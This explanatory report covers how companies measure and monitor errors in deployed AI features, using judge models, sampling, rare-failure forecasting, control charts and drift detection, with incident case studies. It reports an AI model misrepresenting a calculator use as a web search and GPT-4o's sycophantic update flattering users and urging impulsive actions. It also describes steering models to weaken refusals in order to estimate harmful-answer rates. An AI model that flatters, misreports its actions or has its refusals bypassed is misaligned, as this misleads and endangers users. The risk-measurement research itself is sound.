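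The biggest difference is that errors in live text may be much rarer. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when using a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Under that condition, a judge that is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers has to be correct about 85% of the time when half the answers are wrong, and about 99.9% of the time when 1 in 1,000 is wrong.

The next table applies the published formulas to the example feature and its judge. It shows how many artifacts people would have to check to estimate the feature's 0.1% error rate to within 0.01 percentage points, if the judge had labeled enough artifacts to make its flag rate practically exact.

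| Method | Human checks |
|---|---|
| Random sample without a judge | 384,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 9.7 million |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 7.6 million |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 369,000 |
| Separate random samples of flagged and passed artifacts | 77,000 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction takes 25 times as many checks as using no judge, and the best-tuned method saves only 4%. If the judge's false-positive rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, the best-tuned method would save about 43%.

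The last row uses sampling stratified by the judge's verdicts. People would check about 23,000 flagged artifacts and 54,000 passed ones, which one person could do in three months instead of five. Because a person makes every final decision, a bad judge would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. At least for this feature, the judge is much more useful for guiding which artifacts people check than for replacing their verdicts.

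### Errors that the generator and the judge share

A judge model is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same danger in medicine, where a GPT judge may score GPT-written clinical text highly because neither model recognizes its errors.

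Giving the judge the source should help with some of these errors. The judge needs no knowledge of tennis to detect that the name Nadal isn't in the original alert. Errors that come from assumptions both models share are harder to catch. If a summary turns an unspecified nurse into a woman, a judge with the same stereotype may not flag it.

Shared mistakes also make a judge's sensitivity depend on which model wrote the text, so a company that replaces its generator has to measure the judge again. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring error rates for every pair of model and judge.

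Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. That was enough to make the ten judges only about as informative as 3.5 independent ones.

Suppose the example feature had two judges, each with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, and flagged an artifact only if both failed it. If their mistakes were independent, false alarms would drop from 199,800 a day to about 4,000. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.21, there would be about 45,000.

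Using a different kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, so using the two kinds in sequence gained little. Running one judge repeatedly, as MagicSchool does, doesn't catch a consistent mistake, and neither does asking Apple's model a question five times.

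### Estimating a rate and blocking an artifact

An estimate of the error rate can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because it depends only on the totals. But the correction doesn't identify which 9,000 of the 208,800 flags are real, so a company that uses the judge to block artifacts has to act on every verdict, including the wrong ones.

A judge that is poor at measuring can still be a good filter. If the example feature withheld every flagged artifact, users would see 1,000 errors a day instead of 10,000, but would lose 2% of the correct artifacts. Withholding works better on a phone, which can show the original message instead, than for alt text, where blind users would lose about 22 correct image descriptions for every faulty one removed.

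The two uses also need different settings. MagicSchool flags a response only if every run fails it, which keeps the analysts' queue short. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that this rule would be wrong for front-line moderation, because one lenient run lets a bad response through. A filter with a harmless fallback could instead withhold an artifact if any run fails it. Pinterest separates the two uses completely, and its measurement judge never triggers the removal of a post.

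Some systems send the judge's criticisms back to the generator and ask for a new version, which can make the output worse. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model's answers initially met 84% of the requirements in its instructions. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, they met only 70%. Telling the model to revise its answers with no feedback raised the figure to 87%.

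A company that uses a judge to block artifacts also can't use the same judge to measure the errors that remain. The judge has already passed every artifact displayed, so it would report almost no errors while users saw 1,000 a day. People would have to review a sample of the displayed artifacts themselves, and if they reviewed 4,000 a day, they would find one of those errors about every two and a half days.

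## Searching for rare and severe failures

A random sample is as likely to include a given summary of a football score as a given summary of a murder trial. This makes random sampling a fair way to measure errors but an inefficient way to find grave ones. For the example feature, 4,000 random checks a day would find a grave error only about once every 250 days. Other methods focus checks on outputs where failures are more likely, and some can still produce an unbiased estimate for the whole feature.

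### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws risky artifacts more often than they really occur, then counts each of them for less. Let p(x) be the normal chance of drawing artifact x, and q(x) its chance under the new scheme, which statisticians call the proposal. After n draws, the estimate is:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over all draws of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the reviewer finds a fault and 0 otherwise, and the ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight. If an artifact is 50 times as likely to be selected as usual, its weight is 1/50, which cancels out the oversampling. The estimate is right on average as long as every artifact that could be faulty has some chance of being selected.

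A keyword rule might mark 1% of the example feature's artifacts as being about death, crime or illness, and that group might contain 8 of the day's 10 grave errors. The company splits its 4,000 daily checks evenly between this group and the rest.

| | Sensitive subjects | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts a day | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Grave errors a day | 8 | 2 |
| Checks a day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
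| Weight of each check | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Grave errors found in 30 days, on average | 4.8 | 0.012 |

In a typical month, reviewers would now find five grave errors, all on sensitive subjects, giving an estimate of 5 × 0.02 / 120,000, or about eight grave errors a day. The true number is 10. The other two are among the remaining artifacts. Reviewers would find one of these about every seven years, and that month's estimate would jump by 165 errors a day. So if the rule misses a kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and reviewers won't be able to tell from the monthly figures.

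With only two groups, this is nearly the same as stratified sampling. The advantage of weights is that each artifact can have its own, based on a risk score. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube used variants of importance sampling to estimate how many videos broke its rules. Dobi and colleagues use risk-weighted sampling at Pinterest.

### Making a model fail more often

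A log contains only failures that have already happened. Before release, testers could estimate how often a model would garble a particular alert by running it on that alert thousands of times. But Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that if the fault is rare enough, testers will almost certainly see no failures. Importance sampling helps here too. Testers build an altered version of the model that fails more often, called a proposal model, and sample from that instead. They weight each output by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the altered model's probability of producing it.

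Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. They built the proposal models by steering, which means adjusting the numbers inside a model as it runs, here to weaken its tendency to refuse. Too much steering produces text that the original model would hardly ever write, which makes the estimates erratic. To limit this, they blended the steered model with the original or used it for only the beginning of each answer, and they chose the best settings using a tenth of the requests.

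Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which are closer to the faults of minor product features. However, the researchers tested these on sets of only 20 questions.

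The same experiments show why running each test once is not enough. When asked once, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A news alert can reach thousands of phones, each of which writes its own summary, so one good summary in a test is weak evidence that the others will be good.

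Small changes in wording also matter. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Another model reworded the request 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and the worst version raised the chance to 19%.

The method's accuracy is still unproven for failures as rare as one in a million. Ten thousand ordinary samples can't confirm a probability much below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Testers also need access to the model's internals, a reliable judge model, and knowledge of what to steer toward. Researchers already know how to weaken refusals, but a company would have to find the equivalent for a summarizer that misreports arrest warrants as arrests.

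Pernice and Aranguri take a related approach in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They blend a model with a less safe version in different proportions, measure the failure rate in blends that fail often, and extend the trend to the original model. On one small model, this took up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and beat importance sampling. But they measured only how well the method separated prompts that produced a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from prompts that never did, which is easier than estimating the rates accurately.

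### Predicting the worst case from a smaller test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the worst input will be among far more inputs than anyone has tested. They measure the probability that the model's output will show the fault for each test input. This probability can be 1% even if the model handled the input well on a single run, so a test with no failures still provides useful information.

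They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods, suggests that these scores should follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of inputs with a score above ψ, then for high scores the logarithm of S falls along a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten scores. To forecast the worst of n inputs, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

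In the invented example below, a team has tested 1,000 inputs. Each tenfold increase in inputs adds 0.5 to the highest expected score.

| Number of inputs | Score exceeded by one input in that number | Chance that such an input produces the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
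| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

If the team had run each of its 1,000 inputs once, it would probably have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million inputs would include one that causes a failure more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic models, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low more than twice as often. Their method is accurate enough to warn a company that a feature needs more work before release, but not to report an error rate.

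The researchers drew both sets from the same pool of requests, and the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one. The method did worse when Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested it on real users' toxic prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

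Forecasts can be far too low if the test leaves out a rare kind of input that turns up later. Testing a poll generator on a thousand sports and business stories, for instance, doesn't show how it will handle a story about a death. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its highest scores follow the line the forecast assumes. This cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, but they tried only one very small model on those prompts.

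### Testing by subject

A company can also deliberately include rare kinds of input in the test. For features that handle news or messages, it could start with content about deaths, crimes, health, children and named people, because mistakes about these can do the most harm.

In a pre-release test of a poll generator like Microsoft's, the team could write down what counts as a failure before seeing any polls.

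| Subject | Example article | Poll that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | A woman found dead in a park | Any poll |
| Crimes | A man on trial for fraud | One asking whether he is guilty |
| Health | A recall of a heart medicine | One asking whether patients should stop taking it |
| Minors | A missing 14-year-old | Any poll |
| Named people | A politician's divorce | One asking who is to blame |

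The team then picks 400 real articles on each subject. It adds 400 articles that only sound grave, such as a report of a match that went to sudden death, to see how often the safeguards remove harmless polls. Each article goes through the complete system, including the filters, 20 times, with some variation in the headline's wording. That makes 48,000 attempts, which would take about 400 hours to read at 30 seconds each. Banning polls on articles about deaths and missing children removes much of this reading, because software can count the polls that appear.

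Twenty runs on one article aren't 20 independent tests, so the number of different articles limits what the test can prove. If none of the 400 articles about deaths gets a poll, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.75%. A site that publishes 500 such articles a day could still show nearly four of these polls daily. Lowering the bound to one poll a month would take 45,000 articles without a failure. That is about three months of the site's articles about deaths, which is practical if software does the counting.

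The failure rate in this test applies only to the kind of article tested, not to the feature's output as a whole. If 2% of articles about deaths get a poll, and such articles are 1% of the total, the fault affects 0.02% of all articles.

A company can predict overall rates of misbehavior before release more accurately with ordinary inputs than with difficult ones. OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations with a new model to see how it would respond. When a type of misbehavior changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 after GPT-5.4's release, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of about 10, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment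 Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026).

The maker of a poll generator could replay last month's articles in the same way. But a failure that occurs once per million articles would appear only once, on average, in a million replayed articles, so the company would still need to test by subject.

### Checking whether failures really cluster

After these tests, the team will want to know what the failures have in common. If it compares error rates for 40 properties, such as long headlines or foreign names, a few will probably look bad by chance, and the team could spend weeks fixing a problem that doesn't exist.

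In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a check called JANUS. The team running it lists yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors and splits the examples into two sets. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between examples in the first set that have the property and those that don't. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the examples and repeats the calculation. These shuffled properties, called decoys, have no real connection to the errors, so they show how large a difference chance can produce.

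The team uses the decoys to choose a threshold. Suppose 6 of the 40 real properties and 2 of 200 decoys show a difference of at least 20 percentage points. At the decoys' rate of 1%, about 0.4 of the 40 real properties would pass by chance, or 7% of the six that passed. JANUS accepts a threshold if this estimated percentage is 10% or less. The team then tests the six properties on the second set of examples, where each difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

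In one experiment, a model had to find codes in tables, and some questions were designed to require three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of those questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them variations on this one. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, although another search tool had found groups with error rates as high as 93%. In a related analysis, one property passed the decoy check with a difference of 36 points, but the difference shrank to 5 points in the second set.

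The decoys may not be worth using. When the researchers removed all real patterns from the data, JANUS still confirmed at least one false pattern in up to 8.5% of runs, compared with no more than 1.6% for a standard statistical correction followed by the same second check. Using more decoys narrowed the gap. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS also confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Setting the list of properties in advance and checking the results on fresh examples seem more important than the choice between decoys and the standard correction.

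The 10-point minimum is also a poor fit for a feature with few errors. If one group of artifacts has an error rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%, JANUS would discard the group because the difference is only 0.9 points, even though its error rate is ten times as high. The procedure is better suited to test results broken down by subject, where failures can be much more common.

### When users see only the top choice

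Some features generate several candidate outputs and show users only the one that a ranking model scores highest. The error rate among all the candidates can then be very different from the rate among the outputs that users see.

Suppose a feature writes 100 headlines for each article and shows the one with the highest predicted chance of a click. One candidate in 1,000 is false. If the ranking model always ranks false headlines first, 9.5% of the displayed headlines will be false, but almost none will be if it always ranks them last. Reviewers who sampled the candidates would measure 0.1% in both cases.

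*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) reports this effect in a different field, where models predict which chemical, material or computer design will perform best so that researchers don't have to test every one. It compares two models trained by the same recipe, each of which seriously overrated about 25% of all candidates. When choosing from 1,000 candidates at a time, one model never overrated its top choice and the other always did.

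Their solution is to check only the top choices. About 300 checks without a failure would show that at most 1% of them are bad. A company that instead sampled all the candidates, with 100 in each group, would have to show that at most 1 in 10,000 was bad, which would take about 30,000 checks without a failure. A perfectly safe feature could still fail this test.

The mathematics applies to any system that shows its highest-scoring option, but the experiments involved numerical predictions, not text. Each company would have to measure whether predicted clicks favor false headlines. Ma and Zhao also find that the result holds only for the model tested, so a company should repeat the check after retraining. For a model retrained every day, like Taobao's, 300 checks at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours a day.

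### Failures nobody has defined

All these methods depend on somebody describing the failure in advance. Steering needs a fault to steer toward, and forecasting needs a way to score how close each input comes to failing. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that JANUS can't find a pattern that nobody proposed.

A careful team would probably have predicted polls about deaths. It would have been less likely to predict that Instagram's model would turn a rabbit video without a caption into advice on feeding pets. Spotify's timezone bug would have been even harder to predict.

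Open-ended review can find some of these surprises. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. No existing category covered this, but according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding*, an automated audit of the replayed conversations would have caught it before release. A company with a minor feature could do something similar by giving reviewers a few hundred outputs a week, along with the source material, and asking what looks wrong rather than giving them a checklist.

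This works only for fairly common surprises. At 300 artifacts a week, reviewers would probably notice within days a fault that affects 1 in 100, but would need about 64 years on average to come across one that affects 1 in a million. The example feature would produce ten artifacts with the rarer fault every day, so users would almost certainly see it first.

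## Detecting changes and anomalies while a feature runs

A feature can pass every test before release and get worse afterwards, even if nobody at the company has changed it. Drift is a change over time in a feature's inputs, outputs or error rate. It can start when a supplier replaces the underlying model, when users begin receiving a different kind of message, or when an engineer edits one line of a prompt.

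Suppliers seem to change their models often without saying so. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly tests of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. Each test requested a single token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probability the model gave it. A sudden shift in these probabilities suggested that the service had changed. The researchers call undisclosed changes "pervasive", but they had no complete record of real changes to check their detections against.

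### What a company can track without reading everything

Software can calculate a few simple numbers for every output, or for a large sample, and compare them with last month's. Most changes in these numbers have more than one possible explanation.

| Signal | Example of a change | Possible cause other than a new fault |
|---|---|---|
| Input mix | Twice as many news alerts about deaths | An earthquake |
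| Output length | Summaries shrink from 12 words to 7 | Shorter messages |
| Refusals | The model declines 5% of texts instead of 1% | A wave of abusive spam |
| Repeated phrases | One in ten captions contains "cozy vibes" | The start of winter |
| Embeddings | Product descriptions move away from last month's average | A new range of products |
| Judge flags | The flag rate doubles | A change in the judge model |
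| Edits | Sellers rewrite more of the drafts | New sellers with stricter standards |
| Complaints | Reports triple in a day | A newspaper article about the feature |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts about similar things have similar numbers. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes a signal that takes less computation than embeddings, based on how often a model uses its most common word, its second most common, and so on. Software fits a curve to these frequencies in the latest outputs and compares its shape with that of a curve fitted to earlier outputs.

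Ordinary technical monitoring does not detect changes in the content of a model's outputs. In March 2023, developers noticed that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions and write code differently, with no announced update. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the change was discovered on developer forums after about a week, and no monitoring alert had gone off. The servers were still returning text, so an alarm that counts failed requests would not have been triggered.

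A change in these signals also doesn't show whether anything harmful has happened. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, measures how much the wording of recent comments differs from that of an earlier batch. That number can't show whether the difference affects safety, so the system also has separate monitors for content about identity groups and for toxic comments the model is likely to miss.

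### Unusual artifacts and changed distributions

An anomaly is a single artifact that looks unlike the others, such as an English summary with a Thai word in the middle. Software can detect it by comparing it with normal artifacts. A changed distribution is a difference between two large groups of artifacts, even if each artifact looks normal.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless change in a model's output. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. A single metaphor that mentions a goblin is not suspicious, so only a count across many answers could reveal the habit.

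Anomaly detection and change detection can both miss a fluent false summary. "Netanyahu arrested" has the length, subject and vocabulary of a normal news summary. If the model has made such errors at the same rate since the feature's release, there is also no change to detect. The same goes for Microsoft's poll about Lilie James's death, since the poll format was routine and news sites report deaths every day.

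Embeddings don't solve this problem. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested embedding-based checks on false answers from ChatGPT and found that 87% of them were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the source. The check wrongly flagged every correct answer in this set, but none in another set where the false answers were easier to tell apart. The paper argues that such checks get weaker as models improve, because better models' errors are closer to the truth.

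Finding these errors takes somebody, or a judge model, to compare artifacts with their sources. The results can then go on a chart.

### A control chart

Suppose a feature normally has an error rate of 0.2%, twice that of the example feature, and people check 4,000 random artifacts a day. They will find eight errors on average, but chance might give them five one day and twelve the next. A control chart plots the daily count against a limit that chance seldom reaches, usually three standard deviations above the average. For rare errors, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the expected count:

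limit = 8 + 3 × √8 ≈ 16.5

The alarm therefore goes off at 17 errors.

| What has happened | Expected errors in the sample | Share of days with an alarm | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.4% | About nine months |
| The overall error rate doubles to 0.4% | 16 | 43% | 2.3 days |
| The rate rises from 0.2% to 5% in a group with 1% of traffic | About 10 | 3% | More than five weeks |

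The chart works well when the whole feature gets worse. But if the model starts failing on, say, messages in Welsh, the extra errors add only about two to the daily count, which is less than the normal variation. At 10 million artifacts a day, Welsh speakers would receive nearly 200,000 faulty ones before the alarm went off.

The company could detect this much sooner with the same 4,000 checks by charting Welsh separately. About 40 of the checks are in Welsh. At the normal error rate, two or more of those 40 would be wrong on only 0.3% of days, but after the rate rises to 5%, this would happen on 60% of days. An alarm set at two errors in a day would therefore go off within two days on average.

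A fault can be concentrated in a small share of outputs, as it was with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. Responses using the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Their rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found the cause only after it compared groups of users.

### The false alarms that many charts create

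Grouping works well, but a separate chart for every language, subject, app version and server would produce so many false alarms that people would soon stop investigating them. With 100 groups of equal size and a 0.3% daily chance of a false alarm on each chart, a company would get about two false alarms a week. Tracking all eight signals in the earlier table for every group would bring that to more than two a day, if their charts had the same false-alarm rate.

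Raising the limit from two errors to three cuts false alarms across the 100 error charts to about one every four months. The Welsh chart would then go off on 32% of days instead of 60%, so the average wait for an alarm would be about three days. That seems worthwhile, since one more day of errors does less harm than a team that ignores its alarms.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects smaller changes by adding up evidence from several days. For the feature with eight expected errors a day, it could use this rule:

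today's sum = yesterday's sum + today's errors − 10, or zero if that is negative

The alarm goes off when the sum reaches 10. On normal days the sum keeps falling back to zero, because the average of eight errors is less than the 10 subtracted each day. But four days with 12, 13, 11 and 14 errors bring it to 2, 5, 6 and then 10, although no single day reached the ordinary chart's limit of 17. If the average rises from 8 to 12, this chart raises an alarm in about five and a half days, compared with ten for the ordinary chart, and it has slightly fewer false alarms. For the fault in Welsh, it cuts the wait from more than five weeks to about three, which is still far longer than with a chart for Welsh alone.

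*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American retailer Target monitors its product recommendations. Every four hours, a judge model scores a sample of recommendations from 1 to 10. The system warns staff if, compared with the past seven days, the average score is at least 1.5 points lower or the share of low scores is at least 15 percentage points higher. To catch slower decline, it also compares the past seven days with the past 30 and warns of a one-point drop.

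A moving baseline can miss a slow decline. If the average score fell steadily by two points a month, the gap between the seven-day and 30-day averages would be only about 0.8 points, so neither score warning would ever go off. Comparing each week with a fixed period, such as the first month after release, would reveal the decline. Nesen and colleagues chose their limits by judgment and haven't yet measured how quickly the warnings come or how many are false.

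The rest of the system has a better record and found two real faults in over six months. One was a calculation error that spoiled recommendations for rarely viewed products in a few categories. These products had so little traffic that the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in the shop's overall click rate. Reviewers' time was limited here too. Partly to keep the number of alerts manageable, Target uses a judge prompt that caught 58% of bad recommendations in a test, instead of an earlier one that had caught 75%.

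Choosing a baseline is difficult even for specialists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held workshops on monitoring AI in 2025, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants still lacked agreed baselines, limits for triggering a review, and reliably correct answers to compare outputs with.

### Looking for a change nobody has described

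Every chart so far requires somebody to decide in advance what to count. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that a narrow measure, such as the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance, reacts quickly to one kind of change but misses others. A broad measure, such as the average distance between embeddings, covers more kinds of change but reacts slowly.

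In their method, software keeps revising its guess about what has changed, and betting limits the false alarms. Before each new text arrives, the software stakes part of its imaginary money on its current guess. It wins if the new text fits the guess better than a set of older reference texts does, and loses if the fit is worse. It also receives one new unit of money per text:

new wealth = (old wealth + 1) × (1 + stake × return)

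If nothing has changed, the average return is zero, so the software's expected wealth after 500 texts is the 500 units it received. An alarm threshold of 1,000 units therefore produces at most one false alarm per 1,000 texts on average. This guarantee is only approximate when the reference set is small, but 30 reference texts were enough in the researchers' tests.

One test of the method used reviews in which mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The quickest version had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed, and it soon found the right one. Another test used notes that an AI scribe had drafted for rheumatologists in San Francisco, along with the doctors' edits, from 60 days before and after a known model update. All the versions that could revise their guesses detected the update faster than those with a fixed measure.

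The alarm had detected an improvement. After the update, doctors had to restructure notes or delete irrelevant material less often, and many told the hospital that the notes were better. As with Amazon's listings, though, fewer edits can also mean that people have stopped checking the drafts.

These were large changes. If false summaries rose from 0.1% to 0.2% of a feature's output, only one more text in 1,000 would be false, and the method would probably not detect the increase in any reasonable time.

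### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the signals the company had before it released a model update. Automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts and released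 the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Over the next two days the company watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase with volunteers, and announce even minor updates.

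### When engagement rises and accuracy falls

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which its A/B tests also use. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and testing. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe raised the general problem that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target (Goodhart's law).

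The tap rate on AI-generated headlines could rise because more of them are false. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers tap 4% of accurate headlines and 8% of false ones, because the false ones are more surprising. If the share of false headlines rises from 0.1% to 5%, the overall tap rate rises from 4.0% to 4.2%. The dashboard would show a 5% improvement even though false headlines had become fifty times as common.

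A satisfaction score, like the one Google cites for its Discover headlines, has a similar weakness. The remedy is to chart accuracy beside engagement for the same release and stop the release if accuracy falls, even if taps rise. The new version needs its own random sample, because a trial on 1% of users would supply only 40 of the 4,000 daily checks.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the bugs were in the systems that run the models, and that the models themselves hadn't changed.

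From August 5, software sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model, at first 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A configuration error made on August 25 sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Code released around the same time exposed a compiler fault that could make a model drop the most probable next word.

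Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements, had engineers do spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. The tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users had been complaining since early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's server change.

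The complaints were also confusing. Each bug had different symptoms, and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to reach the same server again with follow-up questions, so some people had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

The routing bug resembles the fault in Welsh because it began in less than 1% of requests. A quality chart for each type of server might have revealed it in August, if the test had been sensitive enough. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on its live systems, and it added a check for unexpected characters. One software developer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) thought this response relied too heavily on evaluations, and was more struck by the apparent lack of unit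 tests, which check small pieces of code automatically.

### The same difficulty in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes between March 4 and April 16. First, the company lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Then a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, the company added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more.

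Users' reports were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems at first. The word limit had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found that one score had dropped by 3% only after they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. They withdrew the limit after four days. The bug had lasted 15 days and the lower reasoning setting about five weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had canceled and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

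OpenAI measured the increase in goblin mentions early. A safety researcher who had run into a few asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits, which revealed the 175% rise. But the company didn't find it especially alarming and learned only some months later that it had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training the Nerdy personality. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too.

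All these products have highly engaged users and large engineering teams, and Anthropic says user reports helped it find the faults in both of its cases. The owner of a caption or poll feature will get far fewer reports, so automatic monitoring matters more for these features, even though less is at stake in each caption or poll.

### Responding to an alarm

The first check is whether the feature has changed or only the measurement. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of old artifacts shows whether its verdicts have shifted. Meanwhile, people can read a few dozen of the newly flagged artifacts in less than an hour to see whether they share a language, subject or software version.

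If users can manage without the feature for a day, it makes sense to switch it off before the investigation is complete. Suppose the example feature's error rate has jumped from 0.1% to 5%. It will produce about 21,000 faulty artifacts every hour it stays on. If the company switches the feature off and the alarm proves false, users lose a few hours of summaries or polls. A company can write this rule down beforehand so that nobody has to argue for it during an incident.

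The off switch has to work quickly. If engineers have built a way to do it, a company can take just minutes to stop a feature that runs on its own servers. Apple suspended its news summaries through a software update, so phones presumably kept producing them until their owners installed it. A setting that phones check every few hours would be faster.

Sometimes excluding one subject, such as medical messages, is enough to fix a problem. Reviewers should sample what still gets through the filter before the team treats the problem as solved.

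The repaired version should go to a small share of users first. If a new version has an error rate of 5% and the company needs two days to notice and withdraw it, a full release of the example feature would produce a million errors. A release to 1% of users would produce 10,000, and 400 checks a day would reveal about 20 errors a day, compared with an average of 0.4 at the normal rate. Anthropic now also plans "soak periods" for risky changes, in which a new version runs for a while before its wider release. Some faults, such as the bug in idle sessions, take time to appear.

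A staged release is much less useful against grave errors. If one artifact in a million has a grave error, a trial that produces 100,000 artifacts a day would contain one only about every ten days.

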